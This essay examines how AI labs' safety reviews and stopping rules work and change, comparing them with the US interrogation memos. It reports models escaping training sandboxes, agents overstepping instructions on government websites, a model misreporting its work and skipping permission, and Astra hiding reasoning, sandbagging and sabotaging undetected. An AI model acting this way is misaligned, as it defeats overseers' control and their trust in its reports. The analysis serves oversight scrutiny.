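In September 2025, Google DeepMind extended its safety case reviews to large-scale internal deployment of models that could greatly speed up AI research. It already required these reviews, which assess a structured argument that the risks are acceptable, before public release of a model that had reached one of its capability thresholds. The extension covers one of the most worrying internal uses, but a model below the AI research threshold could still reach staff without such a review.

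Under Meta's framework of February 2025, if a model reached the "high" risk level, Meta would limit access to a core research team and not release the model until safeguards had reduced the risk. A small team is easier to supervise than a whole company, although the Hugging Face attack shows that a model can cause trouble outside a lab even when hardly anyone has access to it.

Anthropic's April 2026 report on Claude Mythos Preview describes a 24-hour review of the model's behaviour before staff could use an early version widely, the first time the company had done this. A day is enough to run many automated tests, and somebody could presumably have blocked wider use afterwards. But it is probably too short to reveal the kind of failure that OpenAI found only when staff gave a model long tasks.

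Google DeepMind's review depends on whether internal use is "large-scale", and Anthropic's came before "widespread" use. Ten engineers trying a model for an afternoon would probably count as neither. If those ten become 50 and then 500 over a month, somebody at the company has to notice when the review is due, and that may well be the person adding the users.

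## Who writes the rules the reviewer applies

A reviewer who can see and veto every proposal still has to apply rules, which someone else often writes. An honest lawyer will clear a harmful strike if the rules permit it, as happened when lawyers widened the category of military targets in the cases Jones describes. So people who control the rules can weaken a review without firing or overruling the reviewer, or hiding anything.

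### The interrogation memos

On 1 August 2002 the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel advised the White House in a memo that physical pain amounted to torture only if it was as intense as the pain of organ failure or death. John Yoo, a lawyer in the office, wrote most of the memo, and Jay Bybee, who ran the office, signed it. A lawyer who accepted this definition and applied it carefully could have approved much that the Army's interrogation manual forbade.

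That memo dealt with the CIA, but the Pentagon soon had the same argument. In October 2002 officers at Guantánamo asked to use harsher interrogation methods, including stress positions and a wet towel to make prisoners feel they were suffocating. Their judge advocate, Lieutenant Colonel Diane Beaver, advised that the methods were lawful with some safeguards. Lawyers for the armed services objected, and the lawyer who advised the chairman of the Joint Chiefs began a wider legal review. The Pentagon's general counsel, William Haynes, a political appointee, had that review stopped. Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld approved most of the methods in December. He withdrew his approval six weeks later, after the Navy's civilian general counsel, Alberto Mora, threatened to put his objections in writing.

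Rumsfeld then set up a working group, which included military lawyers, to study the question again. But the group's leaders told its members to accept the Justice Department's view of the law, which Yoo set out in another memo in March 2003. He argued that ordinary criminal statutes did not bind interrogators acting on the President's wartime authority.

The senior military lawyers objected to the rule itself. Major General Jack Rives, the Air Force's second most senior lawyer, warned that several of the harsher techniques would on their face break American criminal and military law and could expose interrogators and their commanders to prosecution. Brigadier General Kevin Sandkuhler, the Marine Corps' senior lawyer, pointed out that the Justice Department's lawyers did not represent the armed services and had ignored the military's criminal code. Major General Thomas Romig, the Army's top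 lawyer, doubted that American or foreign courts would accept the very broad "necessity" defence the department relied on.

The group's leaders finished their report in April 2003 without showing the objectors the final version. Mora did not learn that it existed until a year later. By the time a lawyer at Guantánamo checked an interrogation plan against the approved list, the objectors had already lost the argument, outside Guantánamo, over what belonged on it. The lawyer could find that the plan complied and sign it in good faith.

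### What the objections achieved

The lawyers were in the working group and objected in writing, but political appointees went ahead. This can be read as proof that the lawyers were weak. Their objections may still have had some effect, since Rumsfeld approved only 24 of the 35 techniques in the report and left out the harshest. Nobody has shown how much the lawyers influenced that decision.

The rules changed after Jack Goldsmith took over the Office of Legal Counsel in October 2003. Within months he told the Pentagon to stop relying on Yoo's March memo. The photographs from Abu Ghraib then became public. In 2005 Senator Lindsey Graham, a military lawyer in the reserves, put the objectors' memos into the Congressional Record. A law Congress passed that December limited military interrogators to the methods in the Army's field manual, so whoever wrote the manual now controlled the rule.

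The new manual, published in September 2006, explicitly banned waterboarding, hooding, forced nudity, beatings, electric shocks, mock executions and the use of dogs. But it let interrogators isolate some prisoners and allow them as little as four hours' sleep a night, which critics called a loophole. It also did not cover the CIA, which could use other methods until 2009, when President Obama ordered it to follow the manual.

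The lawyers' objections therefore lasted, but only with a lot of help. Without the photographs, their memos might still be classified. Their independence also mattered, since Rives could object and still become the Air Force's top lawyer in 2006. But this came too late for the prisoners whom interrogators had mistreated in the meantime.

The lawyers could also appeal to the criminal code, which Yoo could misinterpret but not amend. AI labs, however, can amend their own safety frameworks, and OpenAI and Anthropic have both changed the wording on when they must stop.

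### How OpenAI changed its stopping rule

OpenAI published its first Preparedness Framework in December 2023 and a second version in April 2025. Under both versions, changes to the framework go through the same people as decisions about releases. The 2023 version also required a team that wanted a change to summarise the evidence for and against it. OpenAI left that requirement out of the 2025 version.

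Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023 and has revised it several times. The table compares what each company first promised about stopping with its later wording.

| Version | When development must stop | What lets it continue |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, December 2023 | A model's risk is still "critical" after safeguards | Safeguards bring the risk down to "high" or lower |
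| OpenAI, April 2025 | A model reaches "Critical" capability | OpenAI has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard |
| Anthropic, September 2023 | Models become more dangerous than the company's safeguards can handle | The required safeguards are in place |
| Anthropic, February 2026 | Anthropic has a significant lead over rivals but can't make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained | It makes the case, or it loses the lead |

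OpenAI's change is hard to judge. In the first version, OpenAI (2023) committed to having enough safeguards in place by the time a model reached the critical level, and said that only safety work could continue without them. In the second, OpenAI must "halt further development" until it has "specified" safeguards good enough for that level. Read literally, this would let the company resume once it had written the safeguards down. That probably isn't the intended reading, because the same document elsewhere requires safeguards that sufficiently reduce the risk during development, but an executive under time pressure could cite either sentence.

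The thresholds also changed, some becoming stricter and others looser. In 2023 a model was critical for cyberattacks if it could find and exploit unknown flaws "across all software projects" without human help. In 2025 it only had to do this in many well-defended critical systems, so the rule became stricter. The post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* still calls the new Critical threshold extremely high, and the one below it vague. A model that could survive and copy itself in the outside world with minimal instruction was also critical in 2023, but in 2025 OpenAI moved this ability to a "research category", which it studies without a threshold for stopping.

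OpenAI dropped persuasion from the second version of its Preparedness Framework. The 2023 version had a critical level for a model that could convince almost anyone to act against their own interests, and persuasion was the category that earned GPT-4o its "medium" rating in 2024. OpenAI said the framework should cover only severe harm, meaning thousands of deaths or grave injuries or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, and that persuasion needed solutions across society. It kept separate rules against using its products for political manipulation. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, the blogger thezvi called the argument "entirely unpersuasive", since needing help from society doesn't excuse the company from doing its own part.

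Two other changes attracted less attention. In 2023 OpenAI said it would test versions of a model specially trained for misuse, because an attacker might train one the same way. The 2025 text ties such training to the access users will have, for example if the company releases the model's weights. OpenAI didn't list this among its key changes. *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (Goldman and Kahn, 2025) reported that Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, had accused the company of quietly reducing its commitments. OpenAI had also promised in 2023 that independent outsiders would audit its test results. In 2025 it promised outside evaluations if it judged that a model needed deeper testing, and "when available and feasible".

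The 2025 version also let OpenAI lower its safeguards if a rival released a similarly dangerous model without comparable protection. OpenAI would have to confirm this rigorously, announce the change, judge that it didn't meaningfully increase overall risk, and stay more protective than the rival. These are serious conditions, but OpenAI decides whether it has met them. If a rival's safeguards stop 20% of attacks, a company could lower its own from 90% to 30% and still meet the last condition.

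### The overhaul of August 2026

OpenAI wrote in 2025 that it expected to update the framework again before any model reached the Critical level. It had not done so by 7 August 2026, when it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in its model Astra. Eleven days later it said it was rewriting the framework, most of which dated from 2023, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

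OpenAI's reason was that the old document no longer fit the risks. After the Hugging Face attack, it admitted that its monitoring had not covered every training run in which models used tools. It wanted a broader framework that combined monitoring, alignment and security from training to release.

Critics thought the existing rule should already have stopped the company. *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models* (Nolan, 2026) reports that several of them said in July that the models behind the Hugging Face attack seemed to have reached the Critical level. Tyler Johnston, founder of the watchdog group the Midas Project, agreed on a plain reading of the text. But he thought OpenAI could argue otherwise, because the threshold mentions flaws "of all severity levels" and the models might not have used the most severe kind. OpenAI didn't answer the question directly and said it was reviewing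 the incident with its board's safety committee.

The Astra case shows that "halt" can be read in more than one way. In August OpenAI paused the work on Astra that did not yet meet its stricter security controls, and let other work continue. On 28 August it restarted a large training run for future versions. On 1 September, in *Path to Astra* (2026), it confirmed the Critical rating and judged Astra's safeguards good enough for release. OpenAI may have complied throughout if "specified" safeguards are enough, but not if "halt further development" means stopping all development of the model.

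### How Anthropic changed its stopping rule

Anthropic's original policy sorted models into safety levels, each with its own required protections. If the company's models advanced faster than its protections, it would pause training until the protections caught up. The policy became famous because the pause would apply whatever competitors did.

An early sign of strain came in May 2025, when Anthropic narrowed the security standard for its third level of protection about a week before first applying that level to a model. The standard no longer required the company to be able to stop a sophisticated insider, such as a skilled employee with access to its systems, from stealing the model. Perhaps Anthropic had learned, by trying to meet the standard, that it could not yet meet this part. But narrowing the standard would not have made the model any harder for such an insider to steal.

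Anthropic dropped its unconditional promise to pause in version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, published in February 2026. It now separates what it will do by itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It promises regular public reports on the risks of its models, some outside review of those reports, and a published list of safety goals. It would still delay development to contain a catastrophic risk if it had a significant lead over its competitors.

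Anthropic gave several reasons. Dangerous abilities had proved hard to measure, so it was often unclear whether a model had crossed a threshold. Governments had not made the rules the company had hoped its example would encourage. One company might be unable to achieve some of the protections for higher levels without government help. And if the most careful developer stopped while others carried on, the least careful would set the pace.

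The retreat that the Future of Life Institute criticised is large, because a pause hurts a lab mainly when competitors are close behind, and Anthropic's new policy no longer requires one in that situation. The critics are right about what Anthropic gave up, though the company may also be right that a pause by one lab would achieve little. If Anthropic stopped for six months and a less careful lab took its customers and staff, the world might be no safer. That possibility was as good a reason to doubt the original promise in 2023 as it is now.

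Under the old policy, an embedded reviewer who found the safeguards inadequate could cite a rule that required a pause, but now a colleague can reply that a rival is only two months behind.

### The GPT-5.3-Codex dispute

A company can also change what a rule requires by interpreting it. In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model and the first model it treated as "High" for cyberattacks. The Midas Project alleged that OpenAI skipped some of the safeguards this rating required, and so broke California's new law requiring large developers to follow the safety policies they publish.

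The disagreement is about one row of a table in OpenAI's April 2025 framework. The row's last column lists what OpenAI must do for a model with High cyber capability. One requirement is to have safeguards against misalignment, where the model itself behaves deceptively or escapes control, before "large-scale internal deployment". The requirement has no further condition.

In the column before it, OpenAI wrote that High cyber capability "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out long series of actions without human direction, might let a model get round the company's technical safeguards and undermine its control of every other risk. OpenAI argued that the words "in conjunction with" limit the requirement, so that a model needs the misalignment safeguards only if it has both, and that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked long-range autonomy.

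OpenAI's reading has some support. Safeguards against a model acting by itself matter less if the model can't do so for long, and another table in the framework mentions a report on misalignment safeguards under the heading of long-range autonomy. But OpenAI's reading adds a condition to the list of requirements that the company had written only into the list of reasons. A "No swimming" sign with a note that the currents are dangerous at high tide doesn't obviously permit swimming at low tide. Nolan (2026) reports in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* that Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, thought the text was unambiguous.

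OpenAI called the wording ambiguous and said it had clarified its intent in the safety report released with the model. The timing is the weakest part of its defence, because it could have amended the framework in January, when nobody would have had to guess which model the change was for. Johnston similarly argued that the law lets a company change its plan but not violate it.

OpenAI also had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy, so it relied on substitute tests and expert judgment, including that of the Safety Advisory Group. The Midas Project replied that an earlier, weaker OpenAI model had already topped public rankings for completing long tasks unaided. In its safety report, *GPT-5.3-Codex*, OpenAI said it had no definitive evidence that the model reached the High cyber threshold, but treated it as High anyway. It was equally unsure about autonomy but did not treat the model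 as having that capability, although caution would have meant more safeguards.

The advisory group may have done its job well. If someone asked its members whether the model had shown long-range autonomy, and it hadn't shown any in tests, "no" was an honest answer. By then the important decision was whether autonomy mattered at all, and OpenAI hasn't published who made it.

No regulator or court seems to have settled the question. California's attorney general would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. In May OpenAI published a separate Frontier Governance Framework. OpenAI (2026) described the Preparedness Framework as including practices that go beyond what the law requires. The new document may clarify which promises are legally binding, but it could also leave the more demanding ones without legal force.

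The Midas Project soon complained about the new document as well. In it, OpenAI had said it would give each new model a risk tier from one to three in four categories, including loss of control. *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the company then released GPT-5.6, a preview of that model, and GPT-6 Astra without publishing any tiers. OpenAI again said it was confident it had complied.

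In November the state sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges, among other things, that OpenAI failed to comply with its own internal policies. But the statutes on its title page cover unfair competition and public nuisance, not AI safety, so the court may never decide what "in conjunction with" meant.

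### Good and bad reasons to change a rule

The companies have a strong general reply. They wrote their first frameworks before anyone had built the models those frameworks covered, and it would be foolish to keep a rule after learning it was wrong. OpenAI said in 2023 that its thresholds were speculative and would change.

Some of the changes fit this reply well. The 2023 stopping rule depended on a model's risk score after safeguards, which OpenAI measured by repeating its capability tests with the safeguards in place. A model trained to refuse dangerous questions would do badly on these tests and look safe, even if a clever user could get it to answer. In 2025 OpenAI called this approach flawed and began assessing each safeguard directly. The new method is better, but it gives executives more discretion because it replaced a fairly definite limit with a judgment about whether safeguards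 "sufficiently minimize" a risk.

To judge a revision, it is more useful to ask whether the model about to launch would have triggered the old wording than how soon before the launch the revision came. Timing is too crude a test for companies that release models so often. If a lab launches something every month, any revision will fall within about two weeks of a launch. The GPT-5.3-Codex clarification looks bad because it removed a requirement that, on a plain reading, that model had just triggered. Anthropic's change to its security standard in May 2025 looks bad for the same reason. OpenAI's removal of persuasion is less clear, because no model had reached the level that would have blocked a release.

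Whether a change tightens or loosens the rules also matters. OpenAI's overhaul in August 2026 came when a threshold was about to constrain the company, but the changes it announced at the time mostly added monitoring and security. A company that tightens its rules in an emergency is doing what its critics would want. They would have more reason to complain if the finished framework let a model like Astra pass with weaker safeguards than the old one required.

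The kind of evidence behind a change also matters. Evidence that a test overstates a model's ability to make a weapon is a reason to think the model is less dangerous, whereas news that a competitor is about to release a similar model shows only that stopping would put the company at a greater disadvantage or achieve less. Anthropic's reasons for version 3.0 were partly of the first kind, because thresholds had been hard to measure, but its reasons for dropping the unconditional pause were mostly of the second. The second kind can justify a change, but the company should then say that it is accepting more risk because of its competitors. Anthropic came fairly close to saying this.

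A lab could remove much of the suspicion by applying stricter rules immediately and looser ones only to models whose training starts after the change. If the old rule was mistaken, this would sometimes delay a harmless model for a few months. Exceptions for obvious errors would reduce these delays, but someone who doesn't want the launch would have to approve each one. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in August 2026 OpenAI asked the state to strengthen the safety law it had once opposed. A company can't reinterpret a statute as easily as its own policy, although the interrogation memos show that a determined government lawyer can try to reinterpret one.

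Reviewers may have more influence through a revision to the rules than through the review of any single launch, since changing one word can decide dozens of later cases. OpenAI's advisory group makes a recommendation on every proposed change to the Preparedness Framework. The company has not published what the group recommended in April 2025, so outsiders don't know whether the group asked for the changes, accepted them, or objected as Sandkuhler, Romig and Rives did.

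## When safety review has changed what AI labs did

Labs keep most of their reviewers' recommendations private, as OpenAI has with its advisory group's view of the 2025 rule changes. But announcements, leaks and former staff have revealed enough to compare what some labs planned with what they did.

The table covers fourteen cases, mostly from 2025 and 2026. The last column gives the most likely main cause: a reviewer's judgment, a capability threshold, an incident, a leader's choice or outside pressure. The cases usually had more than one cause, so some of the labels are debatable.

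| Case | Plan | Who objected | What changed, and for how long | Known cost | Main cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google's Bard, March 2023 | Release a chatbot | Two internal reviewers | Google released it, as a limited experiment | None known | None: the reviewers lost |
| Microsoft's Recall, June 2024 | Ship a screenshot search tool with new PCs | Outside security researchers | Microsoft redesigned it and shipped it about ten months late | A headline feature missing at launch | Outside pressure |
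| GPT-4o update, April 2025 | Update ChatGPT's main model | Some expert testers | Nothing before launch; OpenAI began withdrawing it three days later | Public embarrassment | None before launch; then users' complaints |
| Claude Opus 4, May 2025 | Release a new model | Nobody known | Anthropic added stronger filters and security from launch | Not published | Threshold |
| OpenAI's open-weight model, July 2025 | Release in mid-July | Not named | About three weeks of delay for more tests | The delay | Reviewers |
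| Meta's chatbot rules, August 2025 | Allow romantic talk with children | Journalists, then senators | Meta deleted the passages | Public embarrassment | Outside pressure |
| Grok's image tool, January 2026 | Let users edit photos of real people | Victims and regulators | xAI limited the tool in stages | Investigations in several countries | Outside pressure |
| Anthropic and the Pentagon, early 2026 | Supply Claude to the military | Anthropic's leaders | Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms | Government business | Leader |
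| Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | Release a new model | Not named | Only selected partners got access | Sales to everyone else | Leader |
| OpenAI's reinforcement learning, summer 2026 | Keep training | Not named | Two-week pause; the largest run waited until 28 August | Delays, and more computing for monitoring | Incident |
| GPT-6 Astra, August 2026 | Develop and release | Internal testers | Slower development, stricter controls, limited cyber access | Not published | Threshold |
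| OpenAI's top models, September 2026 | Keep training and testing | Nobody known | Pause from 20 September to 1 October | Not published | Incident |
| GPT-6.1 Astra, September 2026 | Release in October | Internal researchers | OpenAI cancelled the release | A finished model | Reviewers |
| Anthropic's next model, November 2026 | Start pretraining | Not named | At least six weeks of delay | Part of its lead over rivals | Leader |

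Reviewers appear to be the main cause in only two of the fourteen cases. That count probably understates their influence, because a threshold has no effect until somebody runs the tests and reports a bad result.

### A cancelled model and a delayed one

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI dropped its plan to put GPT-6.1 Astra into ChatGPT and its coding tool Codex that October. Researchers had raised concerns during internal testing, according to *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (Zeff, 2026) in the Wall Street Journal. The model was better than earlier ones at writing and at finishing difficult tasks without help. But Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it had become less honest with users about what it had and hadn't done, and worse at asking permission before going ahead. She said it sometimes turned to outside tools when that might be unsafe.

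Each fault makes the other more dangerous. Suppose a user asks the model to tidy a folder and it also deletes old files from a shared drive. The user can restore the files the same day if the model reports the deletion, but otherwise nobody may notice until someone needs them.

OpenAI's cancellation of a new model release is the best evidence so far that reviewers inside a lab can stop a release. The model was finished and due to launch within weeks, and AFP's *OpenAI Cancels New Model Release Over Safety Concerns* (2026) noted that OpenAI's annual developer conference was the next day. Still, executives may have had other reasons, since customers won't keep paying for an agent that misreports its own work. OpenAI had also halted training three days earlier amid news of its agents misbehaving on government websites, so the researchers raised their objections at a favourable time.

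Outside experts mostly welcomed OpenAI's decision to halt the rollout. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out*, the complexity scientist Andrea Baronchelli found it "peculiar that we even debate this", since nobody would ask whether a carmaker should sell a car whose brakes sometimes fail. Fazl Barez of Oxford University was also pleased, but said such choices shouldn't depend only on a company's voluntary process. The car comparison supports his point, because a carmaker has to satisfy a safety regulator, whereas OpenAI itself set the standard that GPT-6.1 Astra failed to meet.

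The delay of OpenAI's open-weight model in 2025 was a smaller success for safety review. On 11 July Sam Altman postponed a release due the following week, saying OpenAI needed time for more safety tests. OpenAI's staff trained a version of the model to be as good as possible at dangerous biology and hacking, but even this version didn't reach the "High" level. OpenAI released the model on 5 August. The review delayed the release by about three weeks and, as far as outsiders know, didn't change the model much. If the tests had gone badly, the delay would have been well worth it. But Altman had also postponed the model in June, to add something his researchers had discovered, so a delay alone is weak evidence of a safety concern.

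### What caused OpenAI's pauses

Judging by the dates, the pause OpenAI announced in August 2026 was probably prompted by the Hugging Face attack in July rather than by its capability thresholds. Immediately after the attack, OpenAI stopped running frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools with access to the internet. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. In its August announcement, OpenAI gave both the attack and Astra's test results as reasons for slowing down. In September, it described the two-week pause as following the attack.

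On the night of 6 August, after several days of tests and expert assessments, OpenAI first concluded that Astra might be Critical. It confirmed the Critical rating only after it had restarted its largest reinforcement learning run.

The threshold still had its own effect. From 7 August OpenAI monitored every use of Astra with tools, having previously required this only in training and testing. It also kept work on Astra paused where that work didn't meet the stricter security controls. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) suggested this might be the first time a frontier lab had committed to slowing one of its own models over cyber risk. OpenAI released Astra on 3 September, 27 days after the first warning. It had never announced a release date, so outsiders can't tell how much of that time was delay.

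OpenAI worked on Astra's safeguards during those weeks. In tests where people tried to trick it into helping with forbidden hacking, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, against 59% for the company's previous best model, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also built a test based on the Hugging Face attack, which gave models very hard tasks and a chance to break into the surrounding systems instead. Sol, without its usual safeguards, tried to break in 56% of the time, while Astra never did. Some of this improvement would presumably have come with a new model anyway. OpenAI also designed the break-in test after learning what had gone wrong, so Astra's result may not carry over to unfamiliar situations.

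OpenAI released Astra despite a worrying finding. Its *Safety overview* (2026) says that Astra was harder to monitor than Sol. Astra had more control over its written reasoning and was less likely to put incriminating information there. When testers told it to evade the monitors, it could deliberately do badly on a test without being detected, and it sometimes got away with sabotage. OpenAI pointed out that it had mostly seen this when it told the model to evade monitoring, and that Astra broke fewer rules overall. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol. But if the flags depend partly on reading the model's reasoning, the lower count is less reassuring, because Astra is better at controlling what it writes there.

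OpenAI said meeting its new security standards had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research". Its only published figure is for monitoring, which adds roughly 20% to the computing used to run the monitored models. eWeek overstated this as a fifth of an advanced computing cluster. If the monitored models used half of a cluster, monitoring would add about 10% to the cluster's total load.

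### The September pause

The next pause came after a model in training at OpenAI reached an outside chatbot on 20 September. OpenAI's safety case for the training set-up had assumed that the model couldn't reach the live internet and that monitoring would detect any attempt that succeeded. IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) quotes OpenAI's explanation that it stopped that run, then paused all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models until it had fixed the gap and tested the system again. OpenAI says the pause ended on 1 October.

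Writing down the assumption seems to have helped. The model had done no serious damage, so without a safety case a manager could have called the episode harmless and moved on. But because the company's own argument for safety had failed, somebody had to repair it before training could continue.

Publicity may also have influenced the pause. OpenAI dates it from 20 September, but Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, reports for the Associated Press that OpenAI decided to halt on 25 September, hours after disclosing that it was reviewing several incidents in which its agents had gone beyond their instructions on federal websites. In one, an agent took freely available information from the Securities and Exchange Commission and posted it elsewhere online. Lawmakers were already pressing the labs to slow down, though President Trump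 said the United States would not be "putting on brakes".

Staff also put pressure on OpenAI. By August it had lost its head of safety systems, its head of ethics, its chief futurist and a former leader of its safety teams. Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, argued in Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* that more researchers would have left if OpenAI hadn't paused in August. If Freedman is right, reviewers who have no veto can still influence a company because they are hard to replace, but only while they work there and can threaten to leave.

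A pause may also cost a lab less money than it appears to. On 11 September, Siddiqui (2026) reported in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* that demand for Astra had forced OpenAI to stop accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT plan. Pausing training could free some chips for paying customers, though nobody has reported that this influenced the decision later that month.

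### What Anthropic held back

Claw Times reported that in April 2026 Anthropic gave its Claude Mythos Preview model to selected partners instead of the public because the model could find security flaws by itself. In September, OpenAI similarly limited Astra's strongest cyber abilities to a small group of testers. Such limits give defenders time to repair their software before attackers get the same tool.

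Restricted releases are also good for business. The partners are often large companies, and a lab's worry that its security product is too powerful is good advertising for it. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI regarded sales of defensive cyber tools as a critical source of revenue. The danger is no less real for this, but a lab loses less revenue by restricting a release than by cancelling it. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) reported that by early September Anthropic was also responding to customers who found its newer models too expensive and too quick to refuse legitimate requests.

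A lab can also keep a model private because it never planned to release it. In August Anthropic described an unreleased "Model 2", which its staff used heavily for coding and for generating data. The company told Axios that it routinely trains exploratory versions it never intends to release (*Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"*, 2026). If Model 2 was one of these, Anthropic didn't change its plans, and the model doesn't belong in the table.

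That same month, Anthropic said it had no need to pause, arguing in a 186-page report that the safeguards it described were enough. OpenAI announced its pause days later. The UK's AI Security Institute had documented 19 unsanctioned actions by the two companies' models during cyber tests, most of them by Anthropic's Mythos 5, according to Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026). Anthropic may have had better safeguards, or OpenAI may have been more embarrassed. Both companies had safety reviewers looking at broadly similar incidents, so having reviewers doesn't by itself explain why only one paused.

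Three months later, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the stage in which a model learns from a large body of text. Amodei wrote that the next generation needed a higher standard of alignment and security than Anthropic had at the time, and that no incident, or credible concern about one, had prompted the delay.

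Labs rarely slow down without an embarrassing incident to explain. But Amodei announced the decision to slow down as the company's own, and outsiders can't tell whether safety staff pushed for it or he would have made the same choice without them.

Amodei called the six-week delay "very substantial" because American labs are rarely more than a few months apart. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, modelled the delay's effect on when dangerous capabilities arrive. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, puts the median effect at only two to three days, and thinks this is a slight underestimate.

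Both can be right, because they measure different things. A company that starts its next model six weeks late may lose customers to a rival, but its researchers keep working in the meantime and can use what they learn to improve the postponed run. The project expects more from another of Anthropic's experiments, in which the company waits 14 days before using each new frontier model for capabilities research, because that delay adds up over successive models instead of happening once. If Anthropic kept this up as AI took over more of the research, the project's model predicts that it would delay full automation of AI research by a median of about two weeks.

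Days of delay are also a poor measure of what Anthropic said it wanted. If the company spends the six weeks making its weights much harder to steal, the pause could be worthwhile even if dangerous capabilities arrive almost on schedule. The essay also described sacrifices other than the pause. One reader, commenting under StanislavKrym (2026), *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, pointed out that Anthropic was moving a significant number of researchers from capabilities to safety work.

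Anthropic's most expensive refusal concerned a customer rather than a model. Early in 2026 it would not let the Pentagon use Claude without limits on mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon cut its use of Claude and labelled the company a supply chain risk. Hours later, OpenAI announced a deal to provide models for classified networks, as Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows* (2026) reported. OpenAI said it shared many of Anthropic's concerns, though critics thought its agreement left broad room for military use. Anthropic's refusal changed what the company itself did, but it may have had much less effect on what the Pentagon could do.

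### The update that felt slightly off

In April 2025, an update to GPT-4o made the model flatter users. One of several changes in the update rewarded the model when users gave its answers a thumbs-up. People like agreement, so this weakened the part of the training that had limited flattery.

OpenAI's expert testers felt that the new version was slightly off, but the company had no test for flattery that could confirm or refute this. The automated tests looked good, and users in a small trial seemed to prefer the new version. OpenAI went with those results and finished releasing the update on 25 April.

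Within days users were posting examples of the model praising terrible ideas. In one, it congratulated someone who said they had stopped taking their medication. OpenAI withdrew the update and later said that launching it was the wrong decision.

The testers noticed a change in tone but did not clearly warn of flattery, which OpenAI hadn't asked them to look for. A company that stopped every launch because a tester felt uneasy would release very little, but OpenAI could have waited a week and asked the testers to work out what was bothering them. The update had no deadline that would have made the delay a serious problem.

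Afterwards OpenAI said it would treat behavioural problems such as deception or unreliability as reasons to block a launch, even when it couldn't measure them perfectly. It also promised to give more weight to hands-on testing. Seventeen months later it cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra for deception and for overstepping its instructions. Nobody has shown that these promises led to the cancellation. By 2026, though, OpenAI also had tests for these faults, so the researchers who objected to GPT-6.1 Astra had test scores to support their case.

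### Google, Meta, Microsoft and xAI

Other companies have left a thinner record, and much of it concerns everyday harms instead of catastrophic ones.

The clearest example of reviewers failing to stop a release is Google's chatbot Bard. In March 2023, Google was in a hurry to catch up with ChatGPT, which had come out four months earlier. The New York Times reported that two employees who reviewed AI products tried to stop Bard's release because they thought it made inaccurate and dangerous statements. According to the newspaper's sources, the director of their group, Jen Gennai, removed their recommendation from the risk assessment and played down the dangers. Gennai replied that the reviewers weren't supposed to say whether Bard should go ahead, because it was an experiment, and that she had corrected mistaken assumptions and added some risks. Google did limit access at first.

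Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 with stronger protections because it couldn't rule out that the model would help people make biological and similar weapons. That August, Google released Gemini 2.5 Deep Think with extra safeguards after tests suggested that it was nearing a comparable threshold for helping with such weapons. Both labs changed how they released a model, but as far as outsiders know, neither changed the release date.

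In August 2025 Reuters obtained an internal Meta document of more than 200 pages on what the company's chatbots could say, which allowed them to have romantic or sensual conversations with children. Reuters reported that Meta's legal, policy and engineering staff, including its chief ethicist, had approved the document. Meta deleted the passages after Reuters asked about them, and said they should never have been included.

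Microsoft's case also involved outsiders. Recall, a Windows feature, takes frequent pictures of a computer's screen so that its owner can search them later. Microsoft announced it in May 2024, and security researchers quickly showed that an intruder could easily read the stored data. Microsoft made the feature optional, encrypted the data, and released it widely in April 2025, about ten months late. The company's own reviewers had either missed the flaw or failed to get it fixed, and outsiders don't know which.

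xAI moved only under heavy pressure. Around the start of 2026, users of its Grok chatbot were making sexualised pictures of real people without their consent, some of whom appeared to be minors. On 9 January the company limited image generation on X to paying subscribers, and within a week it said it had blocked edits that put real people in revealing clothes. By then regulators in several countries were investigating, and Indonesia and Malaysia had blocked Grok. CNN reported that xAI's small safety team had lost several people in the weeks before, and that Elon Musk had resisted tighter limits. If so, few people were left inside the company to raise the problem early.

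### Staff who doubt the strongest models

Some reviewers now doubt that their companies can safely release their strongest models. Mills (2026) reported on the debate for Axios on 24 November in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, drawing on more than two dozen sources. The sources said that Anthropic and OpenAI both have models far more powerful than any they have released, and have struggled to contain or control them in internal tests.

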